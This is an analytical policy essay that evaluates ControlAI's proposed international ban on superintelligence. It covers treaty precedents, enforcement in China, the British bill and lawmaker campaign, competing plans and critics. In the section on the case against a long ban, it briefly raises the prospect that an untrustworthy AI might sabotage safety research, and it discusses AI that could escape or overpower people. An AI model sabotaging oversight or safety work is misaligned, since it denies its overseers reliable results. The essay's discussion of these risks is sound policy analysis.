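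The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a worse precedent than Miotti suggests. Miotti acknowledges some violations but points out that hardly anyone has used these weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for almost twenty years after signing it. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* argues that the stability of a superintelligence ban, by contrast, "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". Armies may also have avoided biological weapons because they are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that uses them, whereas superintelligence would look much more useful to a general.

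Miotti's other example is human cloning, which he says the United States, China and Russia banned quickly despite its economic and military value. In fact the United States has never passed a federal law against cloning people, and the UN's 2005 declaration against it is not binding. Yet nobody is known to have cloned a person, so a shared taboo can achieve a lot without inspectors. But there was little temptation to break this one, because a government that cloned its best soldier would have to wait eighteen years for the copy to grow up, while an AI company can sell a more capable model at once. Taboos also sometimes fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a court could only punish him afterwards.

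### Surveillance now or later

Docker raised the objection that a global authority over what everyone on Earth may build would be too authoritarian for people to accept. Miotti replied that people already aren't allowed to build nuclear weapons in their back gardens, and most are glad of it. Miotti admits that security requires some sacrifice, but thinks people who care about privacy should want controls early, while only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems and inspectors need to watch only a few places. If every household had such a system, governments could prevent a disaster only by watching every household.

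This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't show that early controls would stay mild. If training keeps getting cheaper, the Commission will have to monitor smaller and smaller computers even if no dangerous model ever spreads. Scher and colleagues, who propose their own agreement, concede some risk of authoritarianism. A treaty could reduce that risk by limiting inspections to sites above a certain size and requiring a new vote to inspect smaller ones, but this would make small secret projects harder to find.

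### Would it work in China?

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to look for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One participant argued that the treaty's success in China depended on four doubtful assumptions: that regulators would be independent, local governments would be loyal, AI companies would comply and the national interest would not change.

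ControlAI wants regulators to be independent enough of politicians that they could even dissolve a company. The participant doubts that Chinese regulators could resist pressure from the state and the businesses it supports, and cites Ant Group, a financial technology company whose huge share sale the authorities stopped in 2020. The case shows how far politics can reach into regulation, but also that Beijing can halt one of the country's most powerful companies within days, which could be useful to a treaty that Beijing supported.

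The participant suggests asking for competence, transparency and oversight instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators belong to Party-led ministries but work alongside IAEA inspectors. This example is encouraging but seriously limited, because China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civilian sites it opens to the IAEA and keeps its military sites closed. An AI treaty with the same exemption would miss the projects that matter most.

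Local officials may have their own priorities, because Beijing rewards them for economic growth and a successful AI company brings investment and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They changed course only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. The participant proposes more international checks, some of them presented as "capacity-building", in which the monitoring body would supply equipment and training and its staff could see what was going on. More central control might also help, though the participant is unsure whether it is compatible with independent regulation. This is the best-supported part of the study, because outside inspections have worked before, but an illegal training run would be much harder to notice than the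 smog in Hebei.

ControlAI also expects companies to police themselves through review boards and safety committees. The participant's counterexample is Pinduoduo, a Chinese retailer with too little internal oversight to stop its apps from exploiting weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data. One case doesn't show that Chinese companies are worse than others, and Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years under Western regulators. The proposed fixes are chips that log their own use and a bigger role for the Party committees already inside technology companies, though those committees would enforce the treaty only as long as the Party wanted it.

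The hardest problem is that the Chinese Communist Party might stop wanting the treaty. China still struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers, so it would have a lot to lose by leaving. It will have less to lose once it can supply itself. The United States is already in that position, and the participant thinks that the country and its leading AI companies may currently be the larger obstacle. To keep both countries in, the treaty would combine sanctions with rewards such as access to markets and chips, senior roles in GUARD and exclusive use of tested models. Access to chips would be a strong incentive for China, but the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022 and would have to reverse that policy.

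Countries might also receive the rewards for joining too late. In Longterm Wiki's copy of another entry, a reviewer comments that states have too little incentive to join the treaty in Phase 0. GUARD belongs to Phase 1, so the first countries to sign would bear the burdens of a ban before the laboratory had anything to give them. The simplest fix would be to create GUARD in the same treaty as the bans. The entry's author, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, went further and proposed oversight that starts at the chip factory and a moratorium on general AI systems, but did not think even this would guarantee twenty years.

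### A thermometer for intelligence

Miotti wants researchers to begin Phase 2 by learning to measure intelligence, as earlier scientists learned to measure heat. People first made crude comparisons, such as putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot, and later built scales and instruments. Our comparisons of intelligence are still crude. We can tell that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, but not how many mice are equal to GPT-4.

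The first measurements would come from tests like the comparison with remote workers, which might show that a model can do 80 or 90 per cent of a salesperson's job. Researchers would use many such measurements to try to build a theory that predicts a system's abilities before anyone trains it. Regulators could then stop development at a safe distance from superintelligence.

Temperature may be a misleading example because it is a single quantity. An AI can be better than any person at one task and hopeless at another, so a single scale for intelligence might hide the abilities that matter. Separate scales for hacking, persuasion and AI research would probably be enough for a regulator. The twenty-year timeline is a bigger worry. Scientists had thermometers in the seventeenth century but did not work out thermodynamics until the nineteenth. Modern researchers have far more money and computing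 power, but developing a comparable theory of intelligence in twenty years would still be fast.

### AI that is safe by design

Miotti also wants developers to specify what a system must and must not do, and then prove mathematically that it will comply. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software. He doesn't expect a complete proof for an AI at first, but developers could prove properties of its most important parts, or show that it can't do serious harm with a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, runs a programme on this called Safeguarded AI, and is considering joint funding and working groups with other countries.

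Helicopter software is a much easier case, because people wrote it by hand for a narrow job. The developer of a system such as a language model would have to prove things about software that nobody designed, and define harm precisely enough for a proof. The proof would cover only the dangers in that definition. Miotti hopes that narrow AI for proving theorems will speed up the work, and mentions Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, but largely through general-purpose models, which the plan would restrict.

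ControlAI's transformative AI is supposed to be a tool. Keep The Future Human defines a tool AI as one that is not highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A system with two of these qualities is riskier than a system with one, and even a tool can be dangerous, as a chainsaw is. Transformative AI would be near the edge of this definition, because a system that automates much of human work has to be capable and fairly general. Its safety would depend on limiting how much it does on its own, and its owners would save money each time they relaxed that limit.

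### Who decides that the ban may end

A Narrow Path lists the aims of Phase 2 in its summary but gives no test for when researchers have achieved them. Miotti's complaint that developers can't predict what their models will do suggests one. Before training each new system, researchers would predict in writing what it will be able to do, and outside testers would check the predictions afterwards. A long series of correct predictions, including some about unusually capable systems, would be good evidence that the science was ready for transformative AI. It would be weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody could test the method on a superintelligence without building one.

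Even if the science succeeded, no one would have to lift the ban. Miotti thinks people should decide through democratic processes what they want to hand over to machines. Whether to build a system is a political choice, though scientists can advise on whether it is controllable.

If the Executive Board made that choice, the effect of a veto would depend on the treaty's wording. If the ban expired after twenty years unless the Board renewed it, any permanent member could end it by vetoing the renewal. If the ban continued until the Board voted to lift it, any permanent member could keep it in place forever. ControlAI's argument favours a ban that continues by default, since nobody could undo the mistake of lifting it too early. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent, because it originally ran for 25 years and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But it also allows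 a country to withdraw with three months' notice. If a superintelligence treaty had the same clause, either the United States or China could end the ban by leaving.

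## Getting a ban adopted: ControlAI's campaign and the competing proposals

No government has adopted A Narrow Path. In 2025 ControlAI began a campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, to present its policies to the people who could pass them. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then brief everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position.

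ControlAI considers it a massive failure that nobody had seriously tried this before. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* says that AI scientists and company executives had known about the extinction risk for over a decade, but that their warnings came with fatalism and inaction. The complaint has some basis. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that when the campaign started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

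Most of the campaign's requests come from Phase 0 of the 2024 plan, which includes bans, safety cases and licences. Countries would adopt these measures at home and then press for a treaty. The campaign now gives less attention to the plan's joint laboratory and science of intelligence.

The British bill of 2026 is narrower still. ControlAI's draft has no licences, no FLOP limit and no end date, so the ban would last until Parliament repealed it. Leaving out the twenty-year term makes political sense, because any fixed term invites argument about its length. Individuals would face up to life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But the offences cover only work done in Britain, so an American company could carry on at home. The draft therefore obliges the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold international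 ministerial meetings at least twice a year.

### What British lawmakers have signed

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, lgonza reports, 125 had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did most of the work, in more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing.

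The statement is mildly worded. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority". They praise specialised AI for science and medicine, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They say Britain can get the benefits and reduce the risks if it keeps its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

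Nobody who signed this endorsed a ban, a computing limit or a treaty. A Labour MP could sign it simply to hold the government to a promise it had already made. In July, Fortune (2026) similarly described the campaign as seeking government recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, and three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing". Their letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the earlier, milder statement, and the number who signed it is not far below the 93 at Westminster who had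 signed the statement by May. But they are only about one in twenty members of the two Houses, and the bill they backed leaves out much of A Narrow Path.

Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined to support the bill but remained open to narrower measures on national security. Without government support, the bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to make the case for a new law, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely pass.

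The campaign has been more successful at getting Parliament to discuss the subject. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In the second, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI for its support and asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI on 19 November (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026).

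lgonza and a co-author wrote the most detailed assessment of ControlAI's campaign. They compare it with eight other campaigns in Britain and conclude that it recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources. Their assessment is not independent, as they disclose. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and has some of its staff as members, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

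Their figures support a more modest conclusion. The 93 supporters at Westminster were split almost equally between the two Houses, so ControlAI had signed up fewer than 50 MPs in sixteen months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months, but it had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, which ControlAI lacked. It is impressive that three people recruited about 70 parliamentarians a year to an unfamiliar cause.

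Whether the signatures lead to a law matters more. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion on climate change. The government then took up the idea, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. ControlAI is weakest at turning signatures into law. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Those totals don't show who persuaded whom, but they suggest that winning over a few ministers would help more than signing up another hundred backbenchers.

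### Canada, Germany and the United States

Miotti wrote in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the campaign had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. More than 100 of them were in Canada and Germany, where ControlAI had one employee in each country. Miotti also credited the group's work with a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament.

Canadian supporters have signed a ControlAI statement that is much closer to the plan, asking their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. The signatories include Conservative MPs, several senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of the party's members.

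In the United States, ControlAI says it has given over 100 briefings to "members of Congress and staff". Most must have been with staff, since lgonza put the number of members briefed by May at 18. The group also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. It does not support a moratorium on building data centres, which is popular with some of its potential allies, because a company or a foreign government could still build superintelligence elsewhere.

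Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban in September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill would go further than ControlAI's British draft. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call such a system AGI. All advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules in place, and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

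Out-Law expected the bill to make little progress against the Trump administration and a Republican Congress. Its sponsors may also make it harder to pass. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents the bill as a project of leading progressives, whereas ControlAI has worked hard to find supporters in every party.

### Four other ways to hold superintelligence back

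Lawmakers who accept that superintelligence is dangerous can choose from several plans. The closest rival to *A Narrow Path* is a draft international agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and the Statement on Superintelligence also came out that year.

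| | A Narrow Path | MIRI's draft agreement | Keep the Future Human | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | Superintelligence, plus AI that improves AI, can escape or has unknown limits | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once | Superintelligence |
| **Computing limit** | Licence above 10^25 FLOP; cap on each data centre | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; monitoring above 10^22 | Ban above 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model | None |
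| **Length** | At least 20 years | No fixed period | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| **Members** | Individual countries first, then a treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | The United States and China, then others | Not specified |
| **End** | A political decision, with no set test | When development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | When countries agree to lift the cap | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

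Aguirre's computing limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. But if algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers held to MIRI's limit would need just under four years to match what Aguirre's allows at the start. The choice of limit therefore matters mostly in the first few years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so Aguirre's training cap would not have stopped them, while MIRI's would almost certainly have stopped the strongest.

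MIRI's agreement deals better with what happens after a ban is adopted, because it restricts research on more efficient algorithms as well as large training runs. A Narrow Path leaves human researchers mostly free to develop such algorithms, which could make its computing limits obsolete. But MIRI's restrictions would require governments to monitor what scientists study and publish, which is more intrusive than counting chips and would be harder to get through a legislature. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

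ControlAI's plan is easier to begin because one country can ban superintelligence without waiting for the United States and China. That country would gain almost no protection until the others followed, so the case for starting in Britain rests entirely on the chance that its example would persuade them.

The Statement has attracted far more signatures than a treaty text could, partly because it leaves out details that people might disagree about. A signatory could favour either MIRI's limit or Aguirre's, or think that no limit would work. But the Statement does have the clearest condition for lifting a ban, which A Narrow Path lacks. ControlAI could adopt that condition and keep twenty years as the minimum.

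*AI 2040: Plan A*, the essay that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others published in July 2026, differs from ControlAI's plan mainly in that it still leads to superintelligence, only more slowly. ControlAI would use its twenty years to develop powerful tools and leave open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Plan A's delay is also shorter. It would last until about 2040, around fourteen years after publication, whereas a twenty-year ban that began today would last until at least 2046.

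### The case against a long ban

Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously still think a long ban would be a mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the ability to restrain AI development among the main things a civilisation needs to get through this period safely, but *AI for AI Safety* (2025) does not rely on restraint alone. Carlsmith hopes restraint can help us stay as long as possible in a "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to speed up safety research enormously but not capable enough to overpower people.

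A Narrow Path would rule out much of this. The automated research forbidden by ControlAI's British draft includes devising methods for evaluating other AIs and designing their feedback and self-correction, which are central parts of safety research. The draft exempts work that a person approves stage by stage, but a laboratory working that way would still lose much of the speed that makes Carlsmith's strategy attractive.

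ControlAI would answer that an AI able to do excellent safety research can also do excellent research on making AI more powerful, and that companies will use it for both. An untrustworthy AI might also sabotage the safety work. The disagreement depends on whether people can reliably check such research before they depend on it. If they can, relying mostly on human effort for twenty years wastes the best tool available. But nobody has shown that people can reliably check the work of systems much more capable than they are, so an exemption for closely supervised safety research seems more sensible than a complete ban or no restrictions.

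Delay would also mean more deaths if superintelligence would cure diseases and slow ageing. Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to start the debate about superintelligence, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and under many assumptions favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

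Whether a twenty-year ban would save lives on balance depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.2 billion over twenty years, which is roughly 15 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, then by a rough calculation the ban would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 15 percentage points to save more lives than would be lost by waiting. The ban passes this test easily for Miotti, since ControlAI thinks extinction is the default, but fails it for someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent. The calculation favours the critics, though, because it assumes that superintelligence would end death at once, leaves out the cures that narrow AI might find during the ban, and gives no weight to future generations, whose existence many people most want to protect.

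A ban could also end badly. If a treaty collapsed after ten years, companies would resume with better chips and ten years of new ideas, and capabilities might jump much faster than they would have without a ban. This is a good reason to restrict chip production and research along with training, but a weaker reason to have no ban, because safety science and regulators might also improve in those ten years.

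Other critics, such as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt the premise. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, only as fast as organisations can adopt it, and that greater intelligence does not automatically bring greater power. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and attacks. They think restricting AI to a few organisations is hard to enforce and concentrates power, which leaves everyone more exposed if those organisations fail.

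Their point about adoption is persuasive for hospitals and law firms, which change slowly, but less so for AI laboratories, which adopted AI for their own research within a couple of years and need nobody else's permission. Resilience is worth having in any case, and a government unsure about superintelligence could still pay for better cyber defences and pandemic preparation. Those measures would do little against the system that ControlAI fears, which by definition could get round them.

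### The politics of late 2026

Recent events have moved governments towards ControlAI's description of the problem, but much less towards its solution. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The letter warned, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham called on nations to insist that humans always stay in control of AI.

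The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes four modest guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 will agree in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. These guardrails would still allow a company that satisfied the experts to build superintelligence.

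ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but it is hard to say how much credit the group deserves for the change of tone. Burnham attributed it to the institute's advice and to conversations with other leaders and the AI companies. The government had also been undecided for months. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain cannot do much without the support of the United States and China.

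President Trump has given mixed signals. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A Manchester Compact might just be compatible with both remarks, but ControlAI's plan needs a treaty with inspectors in American data centres, which would not be.

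The AI companies' own proposals may be a bigger obstacle to a ban than the companies' opposition would be, because the proposals give lawmakers an easier option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He rejects a general pause, but proposed that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

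The waiting period addresses the same danger as ControlAI's ban on AIs that improve other AIs, but on a much smaller scale. If a laboratory would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, waiting 90 days each time would stretch three years of progress to four and a half at most. That delay could be valuable if evaluators used the time well, and the power to block training could in principle stop a model altogether. But the delay would not give governments two decades to build institutions and a new science. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed even this plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), which suggests that the administration is far from supporting a ban.

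The public is more worried than its leaders. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the pollster AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. In September, 73 per cent told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. These answers don't amount to support for A Narrow Path. Someone who wants AI to slow down might be satisfied with Amodei's 90 days, and might change their mind about a ban if they learned that it could take away the assistant they use at work. Miotti is trying to turn the worry into a demand before people have such second thoughts. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".
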